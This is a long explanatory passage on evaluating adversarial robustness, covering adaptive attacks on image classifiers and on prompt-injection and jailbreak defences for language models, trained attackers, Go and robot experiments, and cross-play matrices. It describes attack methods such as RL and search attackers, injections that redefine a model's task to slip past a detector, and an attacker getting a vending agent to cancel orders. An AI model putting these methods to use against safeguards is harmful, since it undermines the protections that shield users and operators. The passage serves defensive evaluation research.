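The next step is to choose an objective, the quantity that the attack is designed to raise. A good objective rises only when the attack gets closer to succeeding. In this defence, only the detector for the category that the classifier chose matters. The developers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong categories, so it could waste its permitted pixel changes on the dog detector while the classifier's answer was "truck". Tramèr and colleagues instead fixed one wrong category in advance, pushed the classifier towards it and then raised that category's detector score. They repeated this for every wrong category and kept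 the best result.

Accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. In another version of the defence that used only the detectors, it fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves. The researchers suspected that the attacks used to train the detectors had also been suboptimal.

The tester then gives the attack more computation until the extra computation barely lowers accuracy. For these detectors, doubling the number of steps to 200 and starting from ten random points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. This was one reason Tramèr and colleagues thought their figures were close to the true robustness.

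Finally, the tester checks the attack, because a bug can make it fail. Carlini and colleagues recommend running it on an undefended version of the model and on defences that other researchers have already broken. If it fails there too, its failure against the new defence is not evidence of robustness.

An attacker can also overfit to a defence. One of the nine defences from 2018 randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers tuned their strongest attack to a small, fixed set of random choices, which left accuracy at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues tuned their attack to the whole range of choices, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

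A tester who runs several attacks should combine them task by task. If F is the set of attackers tried, then

$$\max_{f \in F} \hat{R}(\theta, f) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{f \in F} L(\theta, x, f(x))\Big] \;\le\; R(\theta).$$

The left side is the success rate of the best single attacker, and the middle is the share of tasks that at least one attacker breaks. If two attackers each succeed on 30% of tasks, with no overlap, the left side is 30% and the middle is 60%. Both are lower bounds on the worst case R, but the middle is tighter.

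### Checking that the attack works

Carlini, Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues list results that should always hold if an attack works properly:

| What should happen | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Success does not fall when the attacker may change more of the input | The attack is faulty |
| An attacker who may change the input without limit always succeeds | The tester is applying the attack incorrectly |
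| An attacker with full access does at least as well as one who sees only the outputs | The defence is masking its gradients |
| Many small steps work at least as well as one large step | The search is getting stuck |
| Random guessing finds no successful attacks that the search missed | The search can be improved |
| Doubling the number of steps does not raise success | If success rises, the search stopped too early |
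| An attack tuned to the defence clearly beats one that ignores it | The tuning does not suit the defence |

Most of these checks rely on the fact that an attacker with more freedom or knowledge can do whatever a more restricted attacker did, so if it succeeds less often, the problem is how it searches. An attacker with no limit, for example, can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

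The last check revealed a weakness in another of the 13 defences, which blends each image with others before classifying it. The classifier had 63% accuracy against an attack that ignored the blending and about 57% against the developers' adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues took the small gap between these figures as a warning. When they included the blending in the attack's calculations, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the classifier's 42.5% without the defence.

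Passing every check does not prove that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass their whole list.

For language models, more attempts or more knowledge should still never hurt the attacker. The check with an unlimited attacker is harder to apply, because a jailbreaker may usually write any text and so there is no limit to remove. Success can also become trivial. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who supplies harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, which reveals no new weakness. Testing the attack on an undefended model is more useful, because a working attack should succeed against it most of the time.

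### AutoAttack as a minimum test

Much of this work is routine, and *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) automates it for image classifiers. Its method, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth searches at random without gradients. The settings stay the same for every classifier, and an image counts as broken if any attack succeeds.

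Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic classifiers from recent papers. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy than the developers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and 30 points for eight. One classifier kept 89% accuracy under one of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD and 0% under the other, so a developer who ran only the first would have been misled. The accuracy of the classifier from Mądry's group fell only from 47% to 44%.

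AutoAttack soon became a standard. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench's leaderboard covered more than 120 defended models. A shared test makes results comparable. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that researchers have often tested attacks on different models, with different measures of success and unequal computing budgets.

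Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. Tramèr and colleagues argued in the same year that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences they studied. The two positions are compatible. A fixed set of attacks catches common mistakes with little effort, and failing it is enough to show that a defence is not robust, but a defence that passes still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

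### Twelve defences for language models

Language-model researchers had largely dropped this practice by October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*. Developers mostly tested their defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or ran a generic attack such as GCG with little compute. Nasr and colleagues chose 12 defences, of which three add protective instructions to the prompt, three train the model on attacks, four filter inputs or outputs, and two rely on a test that the attacker supposedly does not know about.

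They used four kinds of attacker, all of which propose an attack, score the result, keep the most promising attempts and revise them:

- The gradient attacker was GCG. They used it against only one defence, a prompt-based one, and it succeeded 96% of the time.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model without safety training. It had five tries per session, saw the response and score after each, and updated its parameters across sessions. To adapt it to each defence, the researchers gave it the methodology section of the paper that described the defence.
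- The search attacker kept a pool of candidate attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote them, another model scored them from 1 to 10, and the search could query the defended system up to 800 times.
- The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. Between them, they beat every challenge.

For each defence, the researchers picked the attackers they thought most likely to work, so the results can't be used to rank the defences. Most attack success rates were above 90%, whereas most of the defences' developers had reported rates near zero.

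The three defences trained on attacks did no better than the rest. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, on 100% of HarmBench requests. StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in data, but the same attacker made the model produce a forbidden phrase in every case tested. The search attacker succeeded against MetaSecAlign 96% of the time, compared with the reported rate of 2%.

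MetaSecAlign is a trained version of Llama 3.3 70B. Nasr and colleagues tested both models, so readers can compare them to see the effect of the training. The last column of the table gives the median number of queries the search needed for its first success, excluding cases where it never succeeded.

| System | Ready-made attacks | Search attacker | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
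| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the filter PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Training cut the success rate of ready-made attacks by six-sevenths but barely changed that of the search. The search did need more queries, 37 instead of 14, a small but real gain. GPT-5 Mini appeared fully robust to the ready-made attacks but failed in three-quarters of cases under search. PIGuard protected Gemini better than most other defences, but Gemini's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 39%.

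Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make an agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. Injected text cannot change that plan, so the attacks would have failed in most of their scenarios. These designs suit only some tasks, but the results are not evidence against using them for those tasks.

### A detector trained against its own attacker

Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming data. If the model fails to repeat the key, the data has presumably hijacked it, and the system flags the data as unsafe. The developers fine-tuned the detector with a minimax objective, the same form as in adversarial training, which made it more sensitive to injections designed to escape it. They reported that it missed almost no injections, even when these were optimised with GCG or adapted by hand.

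Nasr and colleagues required their reinforcement-learning attacker both to get past the detector and to make the protected model perform a different task, such as sorting messages into spam and normal instead of judging their tone. It got past the detector in every case, and the protected model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The attack they describe redefined the model's task instead of telling the model to abandon it, which gives a detector much less to notice. The search used in the detector's training had probably never found such attacks.

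At the start of training, all of the attacker's attempts failed and its scores were uniformly low. It then found a few attacks that partly worked and quickly refined them. A tester with a smaller budget could have stopped before that point and reported a near-zero attack success rate, as the developers had.

Results for MELON, the other defence with a hidden test, give an estimate of how much knowing about a defence helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attacker succeeded 76% of the time without being told about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of how MELON works. An attacker who knew nothing about the defence could therefore exploit most of the weakness, but testing only with that attacker would have understated the success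 rate by 19 percentage points.

Automated attackers also exploit the scoring. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker at one point earned high scores with a trick unrelated to the defence's robustness, so the researchers checked all successful attacks by hand.

### People against search

The contest and the search attacker shared 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

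Whether anyone broke a scenario is more informative here than the share of submissions that succeeded, because that share depends heavily on who took part and how they played. Participants varied widely in skill, and some submitted the same thing repeatedly. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 29% of submissions succeeded without the prompt-based defence Spotlighting and 44% succeeded with it. Taken literally, those figures would mean that the defence made the model much easier to attack.

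Nasr and colleagues concluded that developers could not yet rely on automated attackers alone. GPT-Red has since outperformed human testers in one contest, but people and programs may still find different attacks, so there is reason to use both.

### Attackers that adapt without a human designer

Designing a new attack for every defence is slow, so researchers have tried to build attackers that adjust themselves. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind continually runs a set of adaptive attacks on successive versions of its Gemini models and uses the results to make them more resistant. These attacks catch weaknesses that a fixed list would miss. But they become a less independent test once their results shape the next version, as with a private attack family, so the testers have to adapt them again.

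*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, June 2026) proposed a standard jailbreak attack for language models, comparable to AutoAttack for image classifiers. The paper distinguishes *adaptive* attacks, which a person designs for one defence, from *adapting* attacks, which adjust themselves using the target's responses. Its method, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), is an adapting attack.

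IHO trains a diffusion language model to write attacks. In each cycle, the model writes several prompts for a harmful request, the target answers them, and a judge scores how harmful the answers are. Training then makes the model more likely to write the prompts that drew more harmful answers and less likely to write those that drew less harmful ones, and the updated model writes the prompts for the next cycle. Since IHO needs only the target's answers, it also works on a system that combines a model with filters.

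The team trained IHO on 60 requests from JailbreakBench and also tested it on the other 40. When allowed 512 answers from the target per request, it was the strongest attack on most of the models, which included versions defended with Circuit Breakers and with continuous adversarial training. An attack that learns from a judge may learn to fool it, so the team also used a different judge and human raters. Compared with the human ratings, automated judges overstated success rates by up to 213%, but the human raters still put IHO well ahead of the strongest rival.

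Even a standard attack can resemble one defender's training data more than another's. IHO starts from inpainting, the technique that Hu's group used to generate training prompts for its defence, DAT. A DAT-trained model has therefore already trained on prompts similar to IHO's attacks, so a low success rate against it would be weaker evidence of robustness than the same rate against another model. Nasr and colleagues warn more generally that developers should not treat automated attacks as targets to train against.

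An attacker can also adapt during a single test. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) is a benchmark in which a language model attacks an agent in 21 scenarios. The attacker sees the agent's earlier responses and can change its approach, while the agent starts afresh each round. The attack success rate was 0% to 1% when only the attacker's first turn was counted, and rose to 8.3% to 19.0% over 15 rounds.

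Some of that increase may come from repeated attempts rather than adaptation. An attacker that learned nothing and had a 1% chance of success per round would succeed within 15 rounds about 14% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.14). The first-turn rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often an attacker that can keep trying will succeed, even one that doesn't adapt. To separate the two effects, a tester could compare the adapting attacker with one that makes 15 fresh attempts without seeing any responses.

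The benchmark results also depend heavily on the choice of attacker and scenario. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall failure rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario Opus failed 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 failed 7%. The 95% confidence intervals, 36% to 80% and 1% to 30%, are wide but do not overlap.

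### Is an unlimited attacker realistic?

Developers can object that no real attacker has complete knowledge and unlimited computing power. Limbach and colleagues make part of this objection, saying that the attacks by Nasr's group need unrealistic amounts of computation. They add that an attacker who sends many queries risks being noticed.

Athalye and colleagues reply that a limit on computation does not make a model more robust. An attack that takes ten seconds to find instead of one still exists. Nasr and colleagues accept that security can rest on computational difficulty, as in cryptography, but breaking cryptography takes more computation than any current technology can provide. A defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors has no such protection.

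A provider cannot control how long an attacker computes on their own machines, but it can count requests and close suspicious accounts. A limit on queries can therefore be a reasonable part of a threat model, provided that the provider enforces it across accounts. Wallace and colleagues set such a limit on GPT-Red's trial runs. But only a very strict limit would have helped the defences that Nasr's group tested with search. The median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence, and most searches gained little after 100 to 200 queries.

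A tester can avoid much of this dispute by reporting the success rate at several budgets. Readers can then pick the budget that fits the attackers they worry about and see whether the rate was still rising when the test ended. Reporting results at several levels of attacker knowledge helps in the same way, as the two MELON results show. A defence that fails against a determined attacker may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, as long as nobody mistakes them for a solution.

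### Why a failed attack proves less for a language model

Rando and colleagues argued in early 2025 that robustness is harder to evaluate in language models than in image classifiers. Someone attacking an image classifier can compute how each pixel affects a well-defined error. "Harmful" has no such definition, and text changes only in discrete steps. Attackers usually try instead to make the model begin its answer agreeably, but this does not guarantee a harmful answer. Providers also update their systems without notice, so a tester may be unable to repeat an attack on the same version.

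Rando and colleagues discuss several replies. Some researchers think the field has merely moved from toy problems to real ones, and others point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that the average case may be improving but see little progress in the worst case. They recommend also studying narrower, clearly defined problems. Prompt injection is already closer to this than jailbreaking, because a program can check whether an agent sent an email or deleted a file.

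When an adaptive attack fails, someone testing an image classifier can check the gradients, compare the losses reached from many starting points and, for small networks, compute exactly whether any attack could succeed. Someone testing a language model must rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the same attacker breaks comparable models and whether its success rate had levelled off before the budget ran out. Even levelling off can mislead, because the attacker in Data Sentinel made no progress until shortly before it broke the defence.

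## What happens when a new attacker is trained against the finished model?

A tester can train a new attacker, called a *fresh attacker*, against the finished model rather than rely on the attackers that shaped the defender. The clearest evidence comes from games, where the rules determine the winner and the tester needs no judge. Go programs that had learned to beat their training attackers in nearly every game lost 59% to 91% of their games to fresh attackers.

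### How the test works

1. Freeze the defender, including its instructions and any filters, so that nothing about it changes during the test.
2. Choose a starting model for the attacker that had no part in the defender's training.
3. Train the attacker, usually by reinforcement learning, to succeed against this defender within the stated threat model.
4. At regular intervals, measure its success rate on tasks kept out of its own training, and plot the rate against the computation used so far.
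5. Continue until the curve levels off, then repeat the process with other starting points.

In self-play, the attacker and defender both keep changing, so training can cycle through the same strategies. When the defender is frozen, the attacker has an ordinary learning problem with a fixed best strategy, although training may not find it.

The attacker f that comes out of this process gives a lower bound on exploitability, the amount by which the defender's worst case exceeds the game's value v:

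$$E(\theta) \;\ge\; \hat{R}(\theta, f) - v.$$

In Go, v is 50% if the players take each colour equally often, so if an attacker wins 97% of its games, the defender's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. Nobody knows v for a language model, so we can't tell from the test how much a better defender could reduce the fresh attacker's success rate.

### Simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues ran this test on simulated robots. In one game, a two-legged runner wins by reaching a finish line, and a blocker wins by stopping the runner. Another group had trained the runner by self-play, against old versions of its opponent, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained new blockers for 20 million steps each, starting from random behaviour.

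The best new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the ordinary one. It lay on the ground in contorted positions the whole time, and the runner fell over even though the blocker never touched it. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, so seeing the blocker had made it fall.

The researchers then retrained the runner against this blocker, whose win rate dropped to about 10%. But when they trained another blocker against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the first one had, this time by tripping the runner up. This suggests that the retraining had fixed the original weakness but left a different one. A runner retrained only against the first blocker could also no longer play well against the ordinary one. Mixing in ordinary games helped, but the ordinary blocker still won about ten percentage points more often than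 it had before the retraining.

In a sumo game, new attackers won less often than ordinary opponents against two of the three two-legged defenders, and they performed poorly against four-legged ones. Where new attackers succeeded, their wins proved that self-play had not reached an equilibrium. Gleave and colleagues expect the random start to help new attackers succeed, because they are unlikely to get stuck where the self-play opponent did.

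### Superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and searches possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, and more visits make the program stronger. The attacker had to play by the rules, but it could query KataGo's network on any position.

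The first attacker won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a hard-coded rule, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a second attacker from scratch against the patched program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The new attacker won 96% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. It used what the researchers called a *cyclic attack*, luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. It lost to human amateurs, so it had found a specific weakness rather than a better way to play Go.

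KataGo's developers responded by starting some training games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the updated KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games with KataGo using 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested two later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more of these positions. The researchers also hardened a version themselves over nine rounds, each time training the program against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the improved program. For each program, the table compares the attackers used in its training with newly trained ones. The names are shortened from the researchers' own. The last column gives the computation used to train the new attacker, including the model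 it started from, as a share of the computation used to train the program.

| Hardened program | Old attackers win | New attacker | New attacker wins | Visits per move | Share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | Continuous | 65% | 4,096 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | Gift | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 0–3% | Big | 75% | 4,096 | 9% |
| Nine-round program | A few percent | A9 | 59% | 4,096 | 26% |
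| Nine-round program | A few percent | Atari | 81% | 512 | 5% |
| Nine-round program | A few percent | Stall | 91% | 512 | 9% |

In early 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the attackers Continuous and Gift to its training. By May, Continuous's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% and Gift's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues produced a new attacker, Big, by training an existing one for another 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is a day's work on one graphics processor). This was less than 1% of the computation used to train the program Big beat.

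Every new attacker except Gift used some form of the cyclic attack. The forms differ in details such as the shape of the stones inside the ring, but a human who can defend against one can defend against them all. The programs had apparently learned to handle the rings they trained on but not rings in general. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program with a different type of neural network, and a cyclic attacker beat it too. They suspect that self-play may cause the vulnerability, because an opponent with the same strengths and habits gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions.

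The hardening did help at higher visit counts. Atari and Stall won most games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. A9 still won 42% at 65,536 visits, but this was less than the 72% that the original cyclic attacker had won against the unhardened KataGo at ten million.

A Go program may lose often because its opponent is the better player, rather than because it has a robustness problem. The unhardened KataGo, playing normally, beat the nine-round program in 66% of games with equal search, so hardening had probably weakened the nine-round program's ordinary play. This is one reason to report how much computation an attacker needed and whether it also beats ordinary opponents.

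### From Go to language models

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier settings in which to achieve robustness. An attacker has few legal moves, the programs are far better than any human, and resisting attacks does not conflict with a program's main goal of winning. A language model, by contrast, has to accept almost any text and remain helpful while refusing some requests.

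However, the Go attackers could query their target's network freely, which a commercial provider can prevent. The hardening was also limited. Cyclic positions made up at most a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games. In the nine-round program, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, which restricted the number of rounds. Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical. The Go results are therefore good evidence that a defender can have a serious weakness even when old attackers rarely succeed, but weaker evidence that every hardened language model has one.

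*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by training attackers against eight prompt-injection defences. The attacker started as a general language model with four billion parameters. It wrote text to plant in a document and earned a reward if the defended model followed the planted instruction. It trained on 100 question-answering examples, using 15,000 queries to the defender. The researchers then tested it on 13 benchmarks, 12 of which it had not seen in training.

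One target was an eight-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Nasr's group had already broken MetaSecAlign with a search. Ready-made attacks succeeded 4% to 7% of the time, and three methods that run a new search for each attack succeeded 11% to 21% of the time. PISmith's trained attacker succeeded on 87% of single attempts and almost always succeeded when given ten.

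The other seven defences protected a small model that, when undefended, the attacker could break on 92% of single attempts. Five of them left the rate between 82% and 92%. A filter that removes suspicious text lowered it to 49%, and Data Sentinel lowered it to 52%. Data Sentinel is the closest of the eight to a co-trained defender, because its developers trained the detector against attacks optimised to escape it.

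The 52% attack success rate against Data Sentinel averages two very different groups of benchmarks. On seven question-answering and retrieval benchmarks, the protected model still did at least 71% of its work correctly, and attacks succeeded about 80% of the time. On six benchmarks with long inputs, attacks succeeded only 18% of the time, but on most of these the model had also largely stopped working. On one, its accuracy without an attack fell from 100% to 8%. Yin and colleagues attribute such losses to defences that block harmless text along with malicious text.

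Published attack success rates against self-play defenders may be well below what a newly trained attacker would achieve. Liu and colleagues and Paulus's group tested their co-trained defenders with outside attackers such as PAIR, which searches for each attack from scratch. Against MetaSecAlign, PAIR succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 87% for the trained attacker.

### Choices that change the result

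The model an attacker starts from affects which attacks training finds. Big and A9 descend from attackers used to harden the programs they beat, so training them mainly tested whether the old weakness survived in another form. Gift started from an early attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and it found a new kind of weakness. A more capable starting model doesn't always help. When Tseng and colleagues started an attacker from KataGo itself, it made no progress in 50 million training steps. If the attacker is a language model, its instructions also matter. Yin and colleagues' instructions suggested one general approach, so a failure would have been little evidence about other approaches.

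Training is partly random, so a tester should run it several times with different *seeds*, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained without a learning defender were more likely to collapse onto a few strategies, and a collapsed attacker may stop searching before it finds a weakness. If each run has a one in five chance of finding the weakness, a single run misses it 80% of the time, and five runs all miss it about 33% of the time. The tester should judge the defender by the best run, since real attackers keep whatever works, but should measure that run again on new tasks in case its score was lucky.

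The new attacker should get about as much training as the attacker used to train the defender, or it may fail just because it was trained less. This can take a lot of computation. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with roughly as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement-learning phase of a recent production model, which few outside testers could match. The variety of training tasks matters too. Against GPT-5-nano on the agent benchmark AgentDojo, PISmith's attacker succeeded on 24% of single attempts after training on one group of tasks. When Yin and colleagues added tasks from a second benchmark, the rate rose to 52%.

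The reward can lead an attacker away from the intended goal. Gift learned to drag out games until they reached the move limit, where the training program scored the unfinished board. Tseng and colleagues worried that it was winning games it would have lost if they had been played to the end, so they counted games that hit the limit as heavy losses. Liu and colleagues saw a similar problem with jailbreaks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender kept a high success rate, but only about 60% of its rewritten requests stayed faithful to the originals. A tester who ignored this would have overstated how often the attacker obtained the intended harmful answer.

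Developers also can't easily tell when to stop training a new attacker. The attacker that broke Data Sentinel and the original cyclic attacker both made little progress at first and then suddenly improved. The cyclic attacker trained for a few hundred GPU-days before it found a strategy that worked even against strong search. Tseng and colleagues stopped training Big while its win rate was still rising, because further training had become expensive, so the same method could probably achieve more than Big's 75%. Fixing the budget in advance at least prevents a developer from stopping as soon as the result looks good.

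### When the search fails

Yin and colleagues' experiments show that a tester could easily mistake a weak attacker for a strong defender. The researchers also tested MetaSecAlign against an attacker trained with standard GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. This attacker used the same starting model, training examples and number of queries as PISmith, but it succeeded on only 5% of single attempts, compared with PISmith's 87%.

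GRPO scores attempt *i* by its *advantage*,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon},$$

where r_i is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. Yin and colleagues used groups of 15. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, about 98.5% of such groups contain no success at all. When a success does occur, the attacker tends to collapse onto its wording.

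PISmith rewards the attacker for varying its output, most strongly when successes are rare, and gives rare successes up to five times their normal weight in training. It also drops the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The attacker's success rate was 9% without the reward for variety and 57% without the extra weight.

A *control run* can help to separate a weak attacker from a strong defender. Just as testers can check an adaptive attack on a defence that is already broken, they can train the same attacker, with the same budget, against a defender known to be weak. Yin and colleagues' results on InjecAgent, another benchmark for AI agents, show that the control must not be too easy. The table gives success rates for single attempts:

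| Defender | Standard GRPO | PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 61% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 99% |
| GPT-5-nano | 11% | 95% |
| MetaSecAlign (8B) | 6% | 99% |

Standard GRPO succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-4.1-nano, so a tester who used that model as the control would have concluded that the attacker worked. Its 6% success rate against MetaSecAlign would then have looked like good evidence of robustness, although a better-trained attacker succeeded almost every time. Testing against an easy control reveals a broken attacker, but not one that stops learning when successes are rare. A better set of controls would include a defender such as MetaSecAlign, which resists ready-made attacks but is now known to fail against a strong attacker.

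A later attacker can also show that earlier attackers missed a weakness. In the nine-round Go experiment, the attackers trained in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the programs they were meant to beat, which could have made those programs look unusually robust. A9 later beat all of those programs, even at high search, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck.

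A control also helps testers judge partial success. Against the nine-round program at 256 visits, Atari won more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original cyclic attacker had learned to beat the unhardened KataGo. At 4,096 visits, Atari levelled off at 4%, whereas the original attacker had reached 97%. A tester who had only these two runs could reasonably have concluded that the hardening worked once the program had enough search, and would have missed the weakness that let A9 win 59% of its games.

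## What does it mean when attacks transfer between models, or fail to?

Training a new attacker takes a lot of compute, so testers often take attacks that worked on one model and try them on another. If the attacks work on both, the two models share a weakness. Failure is harder to interpret, because the second model may be robust or the attacks may be tailored to the first one.

### Replaying texts and moving attackers

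Testers use the word *transfer* for two experiments. In a *replay*, the tester sends the same attack texts to a new model to see whether they still work. In the other, the attacker writes new attacks against the new model, often using feedback from that model. This shows whether the attacker can find weaknesses in a model it did not train against.

Suppose an attacker breaks model 1 on 80% of tasks, and its successful texts then break model 2 on only 5%. If the attacker could experiment on model 2, it might break that model on 80% of tasks as well, using different texts. The 5% correctly measures how often attacks found against model 1 work on model 2, but it is weak evidence that model 2 is robust.

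Replays correspond to a real threat, because an attacker who cannot query a target freely can prepare an attack on a substitute and send only the finished text. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red this way against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red refined its messages in a simulation, then got the real agent to offer expensive items for $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

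Chance also affects replays, because models sample their answers. An attack that works one time in five can enter a collection after a single success, and it will then fail four times in five even on the model where the attacker found it. A tester should therefore rerun each attack on its source model and compare its success rate there with its rate on the model being tested.

### The cross-play matrix

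A *cross-play matrix* is a table of success rates for every attacker against every defender, including pairs that never trained together. Its entries are

$$M_{ij} = \hat{R}(\theta_j, f_i),$$

where f_i is attacker *i* and θ_j is defender *j*. A column shows how one defender fares against all the attackers, and its highest entry is a lower bound on that defender's worst case. A row shows how widely one attacker's skill applies. If attacker *i* and defender *i* trained together, the diagonal holds the success rates of the co-trained attackers.

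Researchers have used such tables to measure how far agents overfit to their training partners. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents in simple games. They repeated each training run several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired agents from different runs. They called the effect they measured *joint-policy correlation*, a policy being an agent's rule for choosing actions. The average proportional loss from playing with a stranger is

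$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}},$$

where D̄ is the mean score on the diagonal and Ō is the mean score off it.

In laser tag, a game where players score by hitting each other with a beam of light, two agents that had trained together scored a combined 30.44 points per game on a small map. Agents from separate runs scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%, although every run had used the same training method. On a larger map, where each player saw less of what was going on, the loss was 71.7%. The loss was only 0.3% in a game about collecting apples and 2.2% in one about walking to a destination, presumably because the agents did not need to coordinate.

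When Lanctot and colleagues trained each agent against a mixture of other agents, the loss in laser tag fell to 5.5% on the small map and 15.0% on the larger one.

### Three attacker–defender pairs

The formula needs some adjustment for attacks because it uses the players' combined score. That score is useful in laser tag, where both players can score, but every successful attack is a failure for the defender, so the combined score of attacker and defender never changes. For games in which the players have different roles, Lanctot and colleagues recommend calculating a separate loss for each player.

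Suppose a developer trains three attacker–defender pairs by the same method with different seeds, then tests every attacker against every defender:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 2% | 28% | 33% |
| Attacker 2 | 31% | 2% | 27% |
| Attacker 3 | 29% | 32% | 2% |

The mean attack success rate is 2% on the diagonal and 30% off it. The defenders block 98% of their own partners' attacks and 70% of the others, a relative loss of (98 − 70)/98, or 29%. The same calculation for the attackers' success rates gives (2 − 30)/2 = −14, a gain of 1,400%, which is so large mainly because the denominator is tiny. The difference of 28 percentage points is easier to interpret.

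To see what could cause this difference, split each entry into four parts:

$$M_{ij} = m + a_i + d_j + g_{ij}.$$

Here m is the overall average, a_i is the general strength of attacker *i*, d_j is the general weakness of defender *j*, and g_ij is the effect specific to that pairing. Each attacker and each defender appears once on the diagonal and twice off it, so the averages of a and d are the same in both groups and cancel when we subtract one group's mean from the other's. Weak attackers or strong defenders can't produce the 28-point gap, because they would lower the rates off the diagonal just as much. The gap must come from the pairing, which means each defender resists its own partner far better than it resists similar attackers.

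A developer who had trained only the first pair would have reported a 2% attack success rate. Repeating the training with another seed would have produced an attacker that succeeds about 30% of the time against the same defender. Even 30% may be far below the worst case, because the other attackers were never adapted to that defender.

The result also depends on when each run is tested. If all three runs happened to stop just after the defender had learned to block a strategy, the diagonal would be low even though each attacker might soon have recovered. Testing several checkpoints (saved versions) from each run would reveal this.

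If all nine entries were 2%, the matrix would show no overfitting to a particular partner, but the defenders might still not be robust. Three attackers trained by the same method could all miss the same attack family. Two kinds of overfitting could also cancel out, because a defender that adapts to its partner lowers the diagonal entries and an attacker that adapts to its partner raises them. Adding outside attackers as extra rows helps with both problems.

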